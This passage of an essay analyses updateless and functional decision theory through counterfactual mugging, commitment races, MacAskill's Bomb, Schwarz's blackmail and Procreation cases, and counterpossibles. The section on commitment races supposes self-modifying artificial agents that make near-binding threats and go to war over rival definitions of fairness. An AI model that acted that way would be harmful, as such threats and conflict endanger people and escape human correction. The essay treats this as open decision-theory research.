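An agent could avoid this by starting with a prior that leaves lizards out. But she needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world she lives in, and the usual candidates include many strange worlds. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives some probability to every computable hypothesis.

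Dai objected that this problem is not specific to UDT. A Bayesian who thinks it likely enough that God rewards people after death for never eating apples will never eat one, and the remedy in both cases is a more reasonable prior. Demski replied that UDT has the lizard problem in addition to the apple problem. The lizard problem is surely harder to escape, because an updateful agent who discovers that she is on Earth can ignore the lizards, whereas a UDT agent can be certain that she is on Earth and still act to please them.

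Another commenter doubted that the lizards would have much influence overall, since for every world that rewards refusal there may be one that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the point but did not expect all of these influences to cancel out. He thinks that unless a broad prior is designed to prevent it, possibilities we would call delusional will often influence the agent more than what she knows about her own branch.

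The same trouble can stop an agent from learning what to value. In an exchange with the commenter cousin_it, Demski considers a powerful machine that gives equal odds to the hypotheses that puppies are what matters and that rainbows are. The machine will find out which is true before it acts. Rainbows are easier to make, so a universe full of them scores 100 if rainbows matter, while a universe full of puppies scores 90 if puppies do. The first column of figures shows the scores if, under each hypothesis, only what the machine makes in the world where that hypothesis is true counts. The second shows the scores if, under each hypothesis, the puppies or rainbows it values count equally in both possible worlds.

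| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the machine acts sensibly. In the second, it makes rainbows even after discovering that puppies are what matters, because under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows have value even in the puppy world.

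Demski calls hypotheses of the second sort "nosy neighbors", and cousin_it asked whether they make sense. They are at least mathematically possible. For instance, a utility function can assign value to what happens inside computations, and some computations are accurate models of other worlds. Demski says it helps his case if such hypotheses are nonsense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense and it is hard to see how an agent could remove it without learning.

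### A digit of pi in place of the coin

It is easy to imagine a coin landing the other way. Now suppose Omega asks for $100 because the trillionth digit of pi is even, and says that if the digit had been odd it would have paid $10,000 to someone who would pay on even. To rule out trickery, let the agent have picked the position of the digit at random before she heard of the game. (What it could mean for the digit to have been odd is a further difficulty. Assume for now that Omega can make the forecast.)

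If she has not worked out the digit, she gives even and odd a probability of 1/2 each, and the policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. But standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. An agent with an ideal prior would have known the digit from the start and would refuse to pay, because her prior would have given the odd case a probability of 0. So telling her to judge by her prior does not settle what she should do until someone specifies how much mathematics the prior contains. Decision theorists on LessWrong use the term "logical updatelessness" for judging from a state in which one has not yet worked out such mathematical facts.

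An agent who judges policies from as early a state as possible, which seems like the natural extension of UDT, can lose money over arithmetic she had not yet done in that state. Before doing any arithmetic, she might give a 10% chance to 17 × 24 being 418. Omega could then ask her for $100 because the answer is 408, and promise that it would have paid her $10,000 had the answer been 418. By her early beliefs, paying would be worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910, so she would pay, and Omega could repeat this with every calculation she had not yet done. Working out what a policy leads to also takes some mathematics. When Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very start and deciding then what to do about them, Demski answered that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor for her to recognize one.

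If she instead judges after thinking, she pays for none of these sums. But she has also computed the trillionth digit by then and refuses to pay, though an hour earlier she expected to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying. She turns down more of these offers as she gets better at mathematics. If she expects such an offer, she has a reason to avoid doing the calculation.

That exchange with Armstrong took place under Demski's (2017) post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which puts the judgement somewhere in between. It uses a logical inductor, a procedure whose probabilities for mathematical claims improve the longer it runs. An agent who can run it to stage n pauses at a much earlier stage, f(n), and uses her beliefs there to choose a policy for using the beliefs she will have at stage n. If f(n) is the base-10 logarithm of n, an agent who can reach stage one million chooses her policy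 at stage six. As long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage six, she chooses to pay, and she still pays after she learns the digit. Since f(n) grows with n, her choice of policy also improves as she gets more time to think.

The proposal leaves open how fast f should grow. With a slower f, she pays in muggings with easier digits but takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and thinks the trade-off is real, because accepting muggings on easier digits means taking crazier possibilities seriously. Richard Ngo later asked whether a still earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Demski preferred to rely on human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. Martín Soto added that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but make the earliest stage's decisions sillier.

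Another response is to be updateless about observations and updateful about calculations. A commenter who proposed this in 2024 was "horrified by the mess" of logical updatelessness and willing to lose money to Omega on digits of pi. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Demski's 2024 post in December 2025, took the similar position that an agent should keep to its prior about physics but learn about logic. This is probably the most natural place to draw a line, but it doesn't remove every reason to avoid thinking, which the commenter had hoped it would. An agent that knows it will update on the digit still does better, in expectation, not to compute it if a mugging is coming. Soto also doubts that there is a sharp boundary between calculation and observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, and doubts that every other agent would respect one.

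### Racing to commit

A mugging by Omega is a strange event, and one could tolerate an occasional mistake about it. The choice of prior matters more if ordinary bargaining has the same structure, as *The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) suggests.

The standard illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare or swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 0 and the other gets −1. If both dare, they crash and get −10 each. If both swerve, each gets −0.5.

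Suppose one driver means to watch what the other does and then respond as well as she can. If the other driver finds this out, she will dare, and the first will swerve and get −1. The first driver would do better to throw her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, so that the other has to swerve. The danger is that the other driver has already thrown out hers. If r is the probability that she has not, and that she will give way, then:

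- Committing to dare is worth r × 0 + (1 − r) × (−10) = −10(1 − r)
- Waiting to respond is worth −1

So committing is better whenever r is above 90%. If both drivers put r at 95%, each expects −0.5 from committing and −1 from waiting, so both commit and get −10.

Kokotajlo describes agents who choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, so each wants to commit before the others do. A commitment counts as earlier here if the agent had learned less about the others when she made it, regardless of clock time. Because she can learn about them just by thinking, the race is to commit after as little thought as possible. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making a whole batch of commitments at once.

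He imagines two artificial agents that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different definition of a fair split. Years later they meet and go to war over the difference.

To the objection that agents that clever would see this coming, Kokotajlo replies that the incentive is to commit before one is clever enough to see it. To the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, he replies that a machine able to alter its own code could make threats far more credible than ours. He isn't certain that the problem is big. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

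Updateful drivers also have an incentive to commit, and the sums above apply to them too, so the incentive does not come from UDT. But an updateful driver who still has her steering wheel will swerve when she sees that the other car won't. If a follower of UDT has judged from her prior that it is best to drive straight no matter what the other driver does, she will keep going even though she can still steer.

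### Letting an act depend on what one learns

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that chicken and the digit of pi involve the same trade-off. An agent who lets her act depend on a piece of information can respond well to it, but anyone who controls or foresees that information gains some power over her. If she ignores it, nobody can use it against her, but she loses its benefit. She can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would itself depend on everything she had learned.

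Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this picture of agents afraid to learn did not match updatelessness as he understood it. In his view, an updateless agent can safely learn anything, because she reacts to each new fact as her past self would have wanted.

Soto agreed, and said that the "scared" agent had been a caricature. His concern is which facts her acts should depend on. She has to decide this from her prior, and different priors give different answers. Two updateless drivers who are both 95% sure that the other will give way can study each other without fear and still crash. Yudkowsky's reply also works better for coins than for mathematics. An agent can have a complete policy ready before she sees how a coin lands. But to work out a good policy for chicken, she has to think about the other driver, and thinking is one of the ways she learns what the other will do.

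Yet an agent can choose a policy between giving way to every bully and crashing into every bully. One commenter proposed that the drivers first try to agree on a fair arrangement, such as a coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each an expected payoff of −0.5. If one of them commits to daring instead, the other should dare back just often enough that the bully expects a worse payoff than the coin toss offered. With the payoffs above, that means daring a little more than 5% of the time, since 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. The victim loses fairly little this way, because she expects about −1.45 instead of the −1 she would get by always swerving.

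In reply, Soto asked why she would go through with it once she knew the other driver was committed, and what would happen if that driver punished anyone with a different idea of fairness. Followers of UDT are used to answering the first question. The second is harder, because the proposal works only if the two drivers' ideas of fairness are close enough, which again depends on their priors. To cousin_it, this showed that the obstacle was game theory, not updatelessness, and that nobody should expect a decision theory to reduce multiplayer problems to single-player ones. Soto largely accepted this, but added that there may still be good practical remedies for the situations agents actually meet.

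Nobody seems to have a general solution to commitment races. Dai listed them among the unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), and added that it was unclear how to make logical updatelessness work. In April 2025 a LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent machine could escape the race by not simulating its rivals until it had made its own commitments. Within days its author found what might be a fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could keep a small clash between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

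### Priors that an agent may revise

Perhaps an agent could avoid these problems by changing its prior in some circumstances. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent who thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to her. Their example is also a game of chicken. Alice plays against a predictor who forecasts her policy and moves first. She plans to dare whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve, but he dares. She then considers for the first time that some drivers might be crazy and dare whatever they expect her to do.

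A closed-minded agent keeps to her plan and crashes. An open-minded one asks what prior probability she should have given to crazy drivers if she had thought of them from the beginning. If it is 1/5, always daring had an expected value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2, while swerving in response to a dare had a value of −1, so she swerves. The break-even point is 1/10. If it is 1/20, she dares, even though the driver coming towards her must be crazy, because a sane predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved. She has replaced her prior with a better one, but she still does not update it on what she sees.

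Open-mindedness can leave Alice worse off. A sane predictor who expects her to settle on 1/5 can dare on purpose, knowing that this will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent cannot both follow the policy that looks best by her revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the policy. When a commenter objected that revocable commitments give up value, they answered that Alice gives up none by the prior she now thinks she should have started with. She does give up value by her old prior, so the answer will satisfy only people who think the new prior is the one that counts.

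They do not say how an agent should set her prior when she thinks of something new, how to treat mathematical discoveries, or when an open-minded agent would choose to make herself closed-minded. Thinking of new possibilities also does not help an agent who had already thought of lizards but gave them too much weight. She would need better principles for setting priors. One of the three later said that they had meant to allow this kind of revision too, but their model does not include such principles.

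Demski goes further and considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent follows UDT with the prior she would have had after updating on her first n observations, where n may be far smaller than the number she has made but must keep growing. She would pay the weekly mugger for a while and then stop. Demski still wants her to pay when Omega comes with a new coin, so n can't catch up too quickly. He gives no rule for how far behind it should stay, and he does not claim that rationality requires the condition.

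An imaginary critic in Demski's post objects that such an agent would want to rewrite herself so that she never updates. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an agent following UDT would leave herself unchanged either. One commenter thought that she probably would not, because her later decisions may be correlated with different facts than an earlier decision to bind herself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when agents using several versions of UDT would preserve their own design. Even a general proof would not answer Demski's other worry, that an agent with a foolish enough prior might preserve the wrong things.

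Demski's best argument for revising the prior concerns people who are building an updateless machine and want it to use their own prior. They have narrowed the options to two candidates but can't tell which is theirs, though the machine will be able to. If giving the wrong candidate even half the weight would lead to disaster, they would want the machine to find out which is right and drop the other. Demski thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse. This shows that one can have a reason to abandon a prior, but not which discoveries should count as learning the correct prior and which as merely learning how the coin landed.

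Demski has also tried treating the agent's hypotheses as parties to a bargain, so that none of them can take everything. Suppose Omega will make its offer five times on the same coin flip, the agent has $500, and she maximizes the product of her final wealth on heads and on tails. Paying once gives $10,500 × $400 = 4.2 million, paying twice gives $20,500 × $300 = 6.15 million, and paying three times gives $30,500 × $200 = 6.1 million, so she pays twice and stops. Demski admits this is only a toy model, since the tails branch gets nothing from the deal and so has no reason to bargain.

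He returned to the puppies and rainbows in *Geometric UDT* (2025). Multiplying the two hypotheses' scores stops the machine from making only rainbows, because the puppy hypothesis would then score 0 and so would the product. But a commenter pointed out that the method does poorly when some hypotheses about what matters are exact or near opposites of others. LessWrong's page on open-minded updatelessness, which Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes UDT as a theory that "in some senses, does not learn".

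## Choosing an option known to be worse

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent loses $100 at a time. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which the same kind of reasoning leads the agent to her death, and argues from it that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each option would bring should choose the option that brings the most. She doesn't need to calculate expected utilities, because she has no uncertainty to average over. MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory has to satisfy this principle.

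He calls his case Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the simulated agent took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and otherwise left that box empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

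The agent has a happy life and is the last person in the universe. She will never meet anyone again, and nobody has forecast any of her later choices. So she has no reputation to protect, and no future predictor will reward her for what she does now.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 and live. A follower of FDT reasons that if her decision function returns "Left" for what she now sees, then the simulation also took Left, so the predictor put no bomb in the box and she saves $100. She therefore takes Left, even though she can see the bomb.

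### The sum from the prior

Let D be the amount in dollars that avoiding this death is worth to her. Before the predictor has done anything, the two policies for what to do on seeing the bomb compare like this:

- Take Left: −10⁻²⁴ × D
- Take Right: −$100, almost exactly

Left is better if D is less than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. But once she considers the bomb in front of her, Left costs D and Right costs $100, so she should take Right if she would pay more than $100 not to burn.

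The two sides disagree in Bomb about whether to update on what is in the boxes, as they do in the transparent Newcomb problem. Demski points out in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the argument for Left doesn't depend on exotic counterfactuals. Bomb is therefore an objection to being updateless, and it also applies to updateless EDT. An updateful follower of FDT would pay the $100.

A Bayesian might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical claim, and that Guaranteed Payoffs therefore never applies. MacAskill answers that people have credence 1 in whatever counts as their evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty. This seems right, because a small doubt about whether the bomb is real would hardly make Left attractive.

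Doubts about the predictor matter more. One commenter thought the agent was more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to be facing the predictor's one mistake in a trillion trillion. Suppose the agent's prior gives one chance in a million that the predictor is a fraud who plants bombs on the toss of a coin. The policy of taking Left then carries a one in two million risk of death, and it beats paying $100 only if D is below about $200 million. A follower of FDT with a sensible prior might well pay. But MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts, and FDT still has to lead her to a good choice.

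Another commenter suspected that the case exploits people's trouble with tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. Even then, a follower of FDT who sees the fine in Left pays $1,000 to avoid paying $100.

### A dollar to a blackmailer

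Schwarz had used a similar case in *On Functional Decision Theory* the year before. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The agent is sure that she will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone.

Schwarz thinks the blackmail victim obviously should pay. If she follows FDT, she instead supposes that FDT's output for this problem is "refuse". The blackmailer would then probably have foreseen her refusal and left her alone, so she refuses. Schwarz objects that she can't choose to be left alone, because the threat has already arrived. He adds that FDT has her judge refusing by scenarios in which she never refuses, because nobody threatens her.

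How reliable the blackmailer must be for refusing to be the better policy depends on the stakes. If he predicts correctly with probability p and ruin would cost her L dollars, a policy of refusing costs (1 − p) × L on average and a policy of paying costs p × $1. If L is $100,000, refusing is better only if he errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions. A commenter pointed out in 2022 that a follower of FDT will pay if the demand is small enough, given how often the blackmailer errs. Schwarz replied, correctly, that some possible blackmailer is still reliable enough for her to refuse him $1, even though refusing him would ruin her.

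Schwarz doesn't think this refutes the theory. He thinks refusing to pay is insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational, and he grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz also suggests making agents resist blackmail by changing what they want. Someone proud enough to prefer ruining both herself and the blackmailer to giving in would refuse even if she followed CDT. The 2022 commenter objected that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. It certainly gives no guidance to an agent without that pride. But Schwarz is explaining how evolution or an engineer could produce people who resist threats without FDT, and giving them pride would achieve that. Changing what an agent wants would not help with Bomb unless she came to prefer burning to death over losing $100.

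### The father's choice

In both cases so far, a defender of FDT can say that people who follow its advice usually do well, because the predictor leaves the box empty and the blackmailer stays away. Schwarz designed another case, Procreation, in which this defence fails.

The agent is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her life miserable, but she would much rather live miserably than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If she follows FDT too, she evaluates remaining childless by supposing that FDT returns "no child" for anyone who faces this problem. On that supposition, her father may well have had no child either, in which case she was never born.

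Say a happy, childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable life as a parent is worth 20, and never existing is worth 0. She is 90% confident that her father's decision was the same as hers. She then compares:

- No child: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10
- Child: 20

She has the child and gets 20. A follower of CDT with the same father has no child and gets 100.

The father did not predict his daughter's choice, and he would have acted the same way if she were going to follow CDT. She therefore gains nothing by following FDT. Schwarz says he can't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

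Some commenters replied that the case is impossible. They argued that if the father had a child for this reason, he must have believed the same about his own father, and so on back to a first ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz answered that the agent only needs a reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. This is enough because the chain could begin with someone who was wrong about his own father.

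Another commenter called the comparison unfair, because a follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, while a follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and none. The follower of FDT does evaluate her options that way, but she already exists and would go on existing if she had no child. If each agent instead had a father who followed her own theory, most followers of CDT would never be born. FDT would then look better, but only because the comparison would credit each agent's theory with her father's choice.

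A defender could say instead that her decision and her father's are separate, because FDT's formula uses the agent's output for her own probabilities and observations, and her father's were surely different. FDT would then no longer require her to have the child, but it would also be harder to say when a predictor's model of someone is similar enough to count as making the same decision.

### A leg, thirty years later

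*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) restates the argument against FDT and adds a new thought experiment to Bomb. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates an agent to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. It wakes her only if it predicts that she would. Waking up is very good for her, and she has now been awake for thirty years.

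Suppose waking is worth 100 to her and losing the leg subtracts 30. Before the forecast, a policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (100 − 30) = 69.93, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. A follower of FDT therefore cuts off her leg. The blogger finds this crazy, because the chance that she is awake is already 100%. In the blogger's view, the disposition to cut off the leg may be useful, but a theory of rational choice is about whether the act is sensible when she performs it.

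In Bomb, a follower of FDT almost never has to burn, but in this case almost every follower who wakes up loses a leg. However, she loses it in exchange for thirty good years she has actually had, whereas the woman who takes the bomb has received nothing.

This makes the sleeper much like Parfit's hitchhiker, who is already safe in the city when she has to pay. Several commenters on MacAskill's critique pointed out that paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so anyone who thinks it rational to pay him must give up the principle or restrict it. MacAskill can consistently keep it because he thinks CDT can assess characters as well as acts. On his view, the right sort of person pays the driver, even if keeping the money is the right act. One could similarly read FDT as a theory of which commitments to make. The sleeper is also a cleaner test than the hitchhiker, because someone might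 pay the driver out of gratitude or because she promised to, whereas the sleeper has made no promise and no one wants her to give up her leg.

### Was it a good bet that lost?

Demski replies to MacAskill that Bomb leaves out part of the problem. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also give a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the "construction", and should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor and her error rate, and agents who would take Left nearly always find the box empty and pay nothing. He therefore thinks complaining about the rare agent who burns is like complaining about a good bet because it happened to lose.

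The standard behind this is what Demski calls prior-optimality, which scores a decision theory on a problem by the utility its followers can expect under the prior probabilities that define the problem. Demski says that UDT is optimal in this sense for any problem that can be written as a single-player game, where following UDT amounts to choosing the best overall strategy. A follower of CDT instead does the best she can from each point in the game onwards. Demski thinks a version of FDT could even accept Guaranteed Payoffs, as long as that principle applies only when the agent is certain from the start.

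The comparison with gambling is incomplete because a gambler who has lost has already staked her money and can't get it back, whereas the woman in front of the bomb can still keep her life for $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost but not yet paid, and who could walk away without consequences. Counterfactual mugging raised the question of whether she should pay, and knowing that the bet was good doesn't answer it.

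FDT's answer also depends heavily on how the problem was constructed. Suppose that a stranger, who forecasts nothing, puts a bomb in everyone's Left box. A follower of FDT would then pay the $100, although she sees the same boxes and each would do the same thing to her. Demski accepts this, and says that FDT treats the two cases as radically different problems while CDT and EDT treat them as one. If she doesn't know which case she is in, she needs a prior over constructions. A thought experiment can include one, but in real life people have to find their own, with all the difficulties of relying on a prior forever.

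Demski is right that MacAskill's Bomb case is possible only because the predictor can err. If the predictor were perfect, nobody who would take Left could find the bomb there. But a defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can use the error rate to explain how the agent got into this situation and still deny that it should affect what she does next.

### Predictors as opponents

In July 2026 Stuart Armstrong gave another defence and proposed a version of the theory called pragmatic FDT. A pragmatic agent first works out which act CDT recommends and that act's value. She then searches the world for processes that seem to compute the same thing as her own decision process after relabelling inputs and outputs. For each candidate, she finds the policy that would be best if the match were real, and weights its value by the probability that it is. If there is no match, she assumes things will go as CDT supposes.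 She adopts the best policy she finds if it beats CDT's act, and otherwise follows CDT. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box if the predictor simulates her, and both if the predictor only checks her for a gene.

Armstrong grants that an FDT agent would choose the box with the bomb, but argues that this is less strange than it looks. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do. In Bomb, the predictor forecasts what she would do if she found the bomb and the note, and if the forecast is that she would take Left, this situation should never arise. Armstrong argues that a predictor who forecasts choices in unrealised situations is another player, responding to the agent's policy as well as possible. This makes the problem one of game theory, where players often accept a loss in one branch to do better in the others.

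He compares Bomb to a ransom demand. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and ask for $100. If the company refuses, it loses the data, but the criminal has wasted his effort and attracted the police. The criminal therefore attacks only companies that he expects to pay, so a company with a firm policy of refusing is nearly always safe. In the one case in a trillion trillion where the criminal misjudges it, the company still refuses and loses its data.

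The comparison makes taking Left easier to understand, but it adds a motive that Bomb lacks. The criminal wants the money and dislikes being refused, and a real company also has to consider future criminals. MacAskill's predictor is dead and wanted nothing, and the agent will never meet another predictor.

Game theory doesn't clearly support choosing Left either. In the ultimatum game, one of Armstrong's examples, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People often reject very unequal offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. But once an offer has been made, a responder who plays only once and cares only about money does better to accept any positive amount. Many game theorists discount threats that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came. Armstrong largely concedes this. Critics of FDT judge the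 branch while its defenders judge the policy, and he doesn't think the word "rational" settles which is correct. His argument shows that the dispute over Bomb is old, but not that taking the bomb is right.

### What the simulation sees

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Wei Dai noted that MacAskill never says what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she takes it. The predictor then forecasts "Left", and a real agent who finds a bomb there knows that the predictor has made a mistake. Her response to the bomb doesn't affect the forecast, so a follower of UDT pays the $100 like everyone else.

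The case is an objection only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, but then someone who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. One commenter argued that she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left, to save the real agent $100. She is almost certainly the simulation if she is someone who would take Left, because her simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does. Someone who would take Right sees a bomb in both roles, so she should think she is about equally likely to be real or simulated. At those odds, she would be foolish to risk burning to save $100, even if she cares about the other agent as much as herself. The argument therefore supports taking Left only for people who would take it anyway.

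Bentham's Bulldog gives two answers to the suggestion that the agent might be the simulation. One is to stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows she is real because she is conscious. But an accurate simulation would reason the same way and falsely conclude that it was real. If the agent could act on the difference, the best policy even by her prior would be to take Left when simulated and Right when real, and Bomb would no longer be a problem for FDT.

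The blogger's other answer is stronger. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent is self-interested, and if she is the simulation, she has no obvious reason to care what happens to somebody outside it.

Dai had made the same point in 2019, and concluded that for human beings there is a version of the Bomb argument that "actually works". Let s be the probability that she is the simulation, which will end as soon as she chooses. If she cares only about what happens to her, she compares:

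- Left: s × 0 − (1 − s) × D
- Right: s × 0 − (1 − s) × $100

Unless she is certain that she is the simulation, Right is better however large s is, but a follower of UDT takes Left.

### Histories with no marker for "me"

Dai traces this to the kind of utility function UDT uses, which assigns a number to each complete history of the world. UDT therefore gives a single value to the history in which a simulated agent chooses Left and a real one then finds the box empty and keeps her $100. To a self-interested person, though, that history is worth $100 if she is the real agent and nothing if she is the simulation. Representing her preferences requires what philosophers call centered histories, which add to each history a pointer marking one person in it as "me". Values that depend on this pointer are called indexical.

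A follower of UDT can still favour one person over others. Her utility function might count only what happens to the woman in front of the boxes and ignore the simulation. But the weight she gives each person must stay the same whatever she observes. Even if she might be the simulation herself, she must still care only about the woman, so she takes Left for the woman's sake.

It doesn't help the self-interested agent either if the predictor forecasts her choice without simulating anyone. She then knows that she is real, but UDT still gives weight to the histories in which she would have found an empty box, just as it gives weight to heads after Omega's coin has landed tails.

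One commenter thought the fault lay with the self-interested person. Before she opens her eyes, she would want to bind herself to take Left. If she thinks she is as likely to be the real agent as the simulation, her expected loss is ½ × 10⁻²⁴ × D from a policy of taking Left and ½ × $100 from a policy of taking Right, so she prefers Left unless D is above $10²⁶. Taking Right later would then only show that she had failed to make a useful commitment. Dai replied that she could say she had made no commitment and that, given her values, it was now rational to take Right. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that such values are somehow wrong.

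The commenter agreed, and suggested that she could adopt UDT from then on, with a utility function that counts only copies who have seen the bomb without having bound themselves. UDT would then recommend Right. Dai saw nothing wrong with this, but thought that she would become selfish in a different and perhaps alien way from ordinary self-interest, and that she might reasonably want to think about it for a long time before changing.

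FDT and CDT differ in more than values. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a follower of FDT cooperates even though each twin cares only about her own winnings. But values do seem to explain much of the disagreement about Bomb, where the follower of UDT gives up her life for the sake of people she knows are not her.

Whether this is an error depends on what UDT is for. Theories of rational choice usually take people's desires as given and recommend ways to satisfy them. If UDT is such a theory, failing to represent a desire that nearly everyone has is a serious defect. A defender can reply that the desire is unstable, since a self-interested person who could rewrite her values in advance would remove the marker for "me". But this shows only that she would like to have different values later, not that her current values are mistaken. Dai himself has since listed what to do about people's indexical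 values among the open questions of decision theory.

For someone building an artificial agent, the issue is closer to a choice of values. Dai's comment ends by suggesting that it makes little sense to give an AI selfish values in the first place, so UDT seems fine for AIs in this respect. A machine that cared only about how the world as a whole turned out, and not about its own survival, could accept being destroyed in one case in a trillion trillion to save $100 in all the others.

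## Supposing that a computation gives an output it does not give

Bomb and counterfactual mugging are objections to being updateless. FDT also requires agents to suppose that a computation gives an output it does not give. This raises a further difficulty, even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the agent has no observation to disregard.

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT compares her options by supposing first that her decision function returns "one box" and then that it returns "both boxes". But what a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If hers returns "one box", it could not have returned "both boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. So whenever she compares options, all but one of her suppositions are impossible. Philosophers use the word "counterpossible" for a conditional whose "if" part could not have been true, such as "If 7 were even,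 8 would be odd". FDT's logical counterfactuals are counterpossibles about computations.

She can't avoid the problem by supposing a different act instead of a different output. FDT judges refusing the blackmailer by cases in which he never threatens her, and in those cases she has nothing to refuse. But as Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, if she were to refuse, then trivially she would refuse, so FDT must have her suppose something else. Schwarz advises FDT's defenders to speak only of what would happen if the function had a different output.

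Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of how to reason about a computation giving an output it does not give "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They would like an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and gives the probabilities that would hold if that sentence were true, but they don't know how to define one, so their formula needs a ready-made graph. Levinstein and Soares still wrote in *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2020 that there was "as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity". MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

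Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be a contradiction. People can also tell, to some extent, when others are predicting them and how those predictions depend on what they do. But the example from mathematics covers only part of what FDT needs. Someone exploring the consequences of an unproved conjecture doesn't yet know whether it is true. A follower of FDT who has finished thinking about Newcomb's problem already knows that her function returns "one box", and to explain why that output was better, she has to say what would have happened if the function had returned "two boxes".

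### Schwarz's three worries

Mathematicians often suppose something to refute it. If there were a largest prime, one could multiply all the primes together and add 1, and this would lead to a still larger prime. In such proofs, mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even if B is a contradiction. Schwarz's first worry is that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

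An FDT agent's function might return 1 for "one box" and 2 for "both boxes". If it in fact returns 1, then supposing that it returns 2 implies that 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. So if the function returned "both boxes", box B would contain a million dollars and, Schwarz adds, a round square, and it would also be empty.

The usual theory of counterfactuals has the same result. It counts "if A were true, B would be true" as true when B holds in all the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B is. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and could not have been fish. The usual theory counts both "if whales were fish, they would behave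 differently" and "if whales were fish, they would behave exactly as they do" as true. Conditionals with an impossible "if" clause are called counterpossibles, and the view that they are all true is called vacuism. Berto and colleagues (2018), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, argue instead that some are true and others false. FDT needs something like their view, because an agent can't compare her options if every outcome would follow from each of them.

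MacAskill raises a related problem that doesn't depend on contradictions. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he pictures one with radically different laws of nature, no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. An agent who imagined such a world for every output except the one her function really gives would find all the alternatives terrible, so whatever she was going to do would look best to her.

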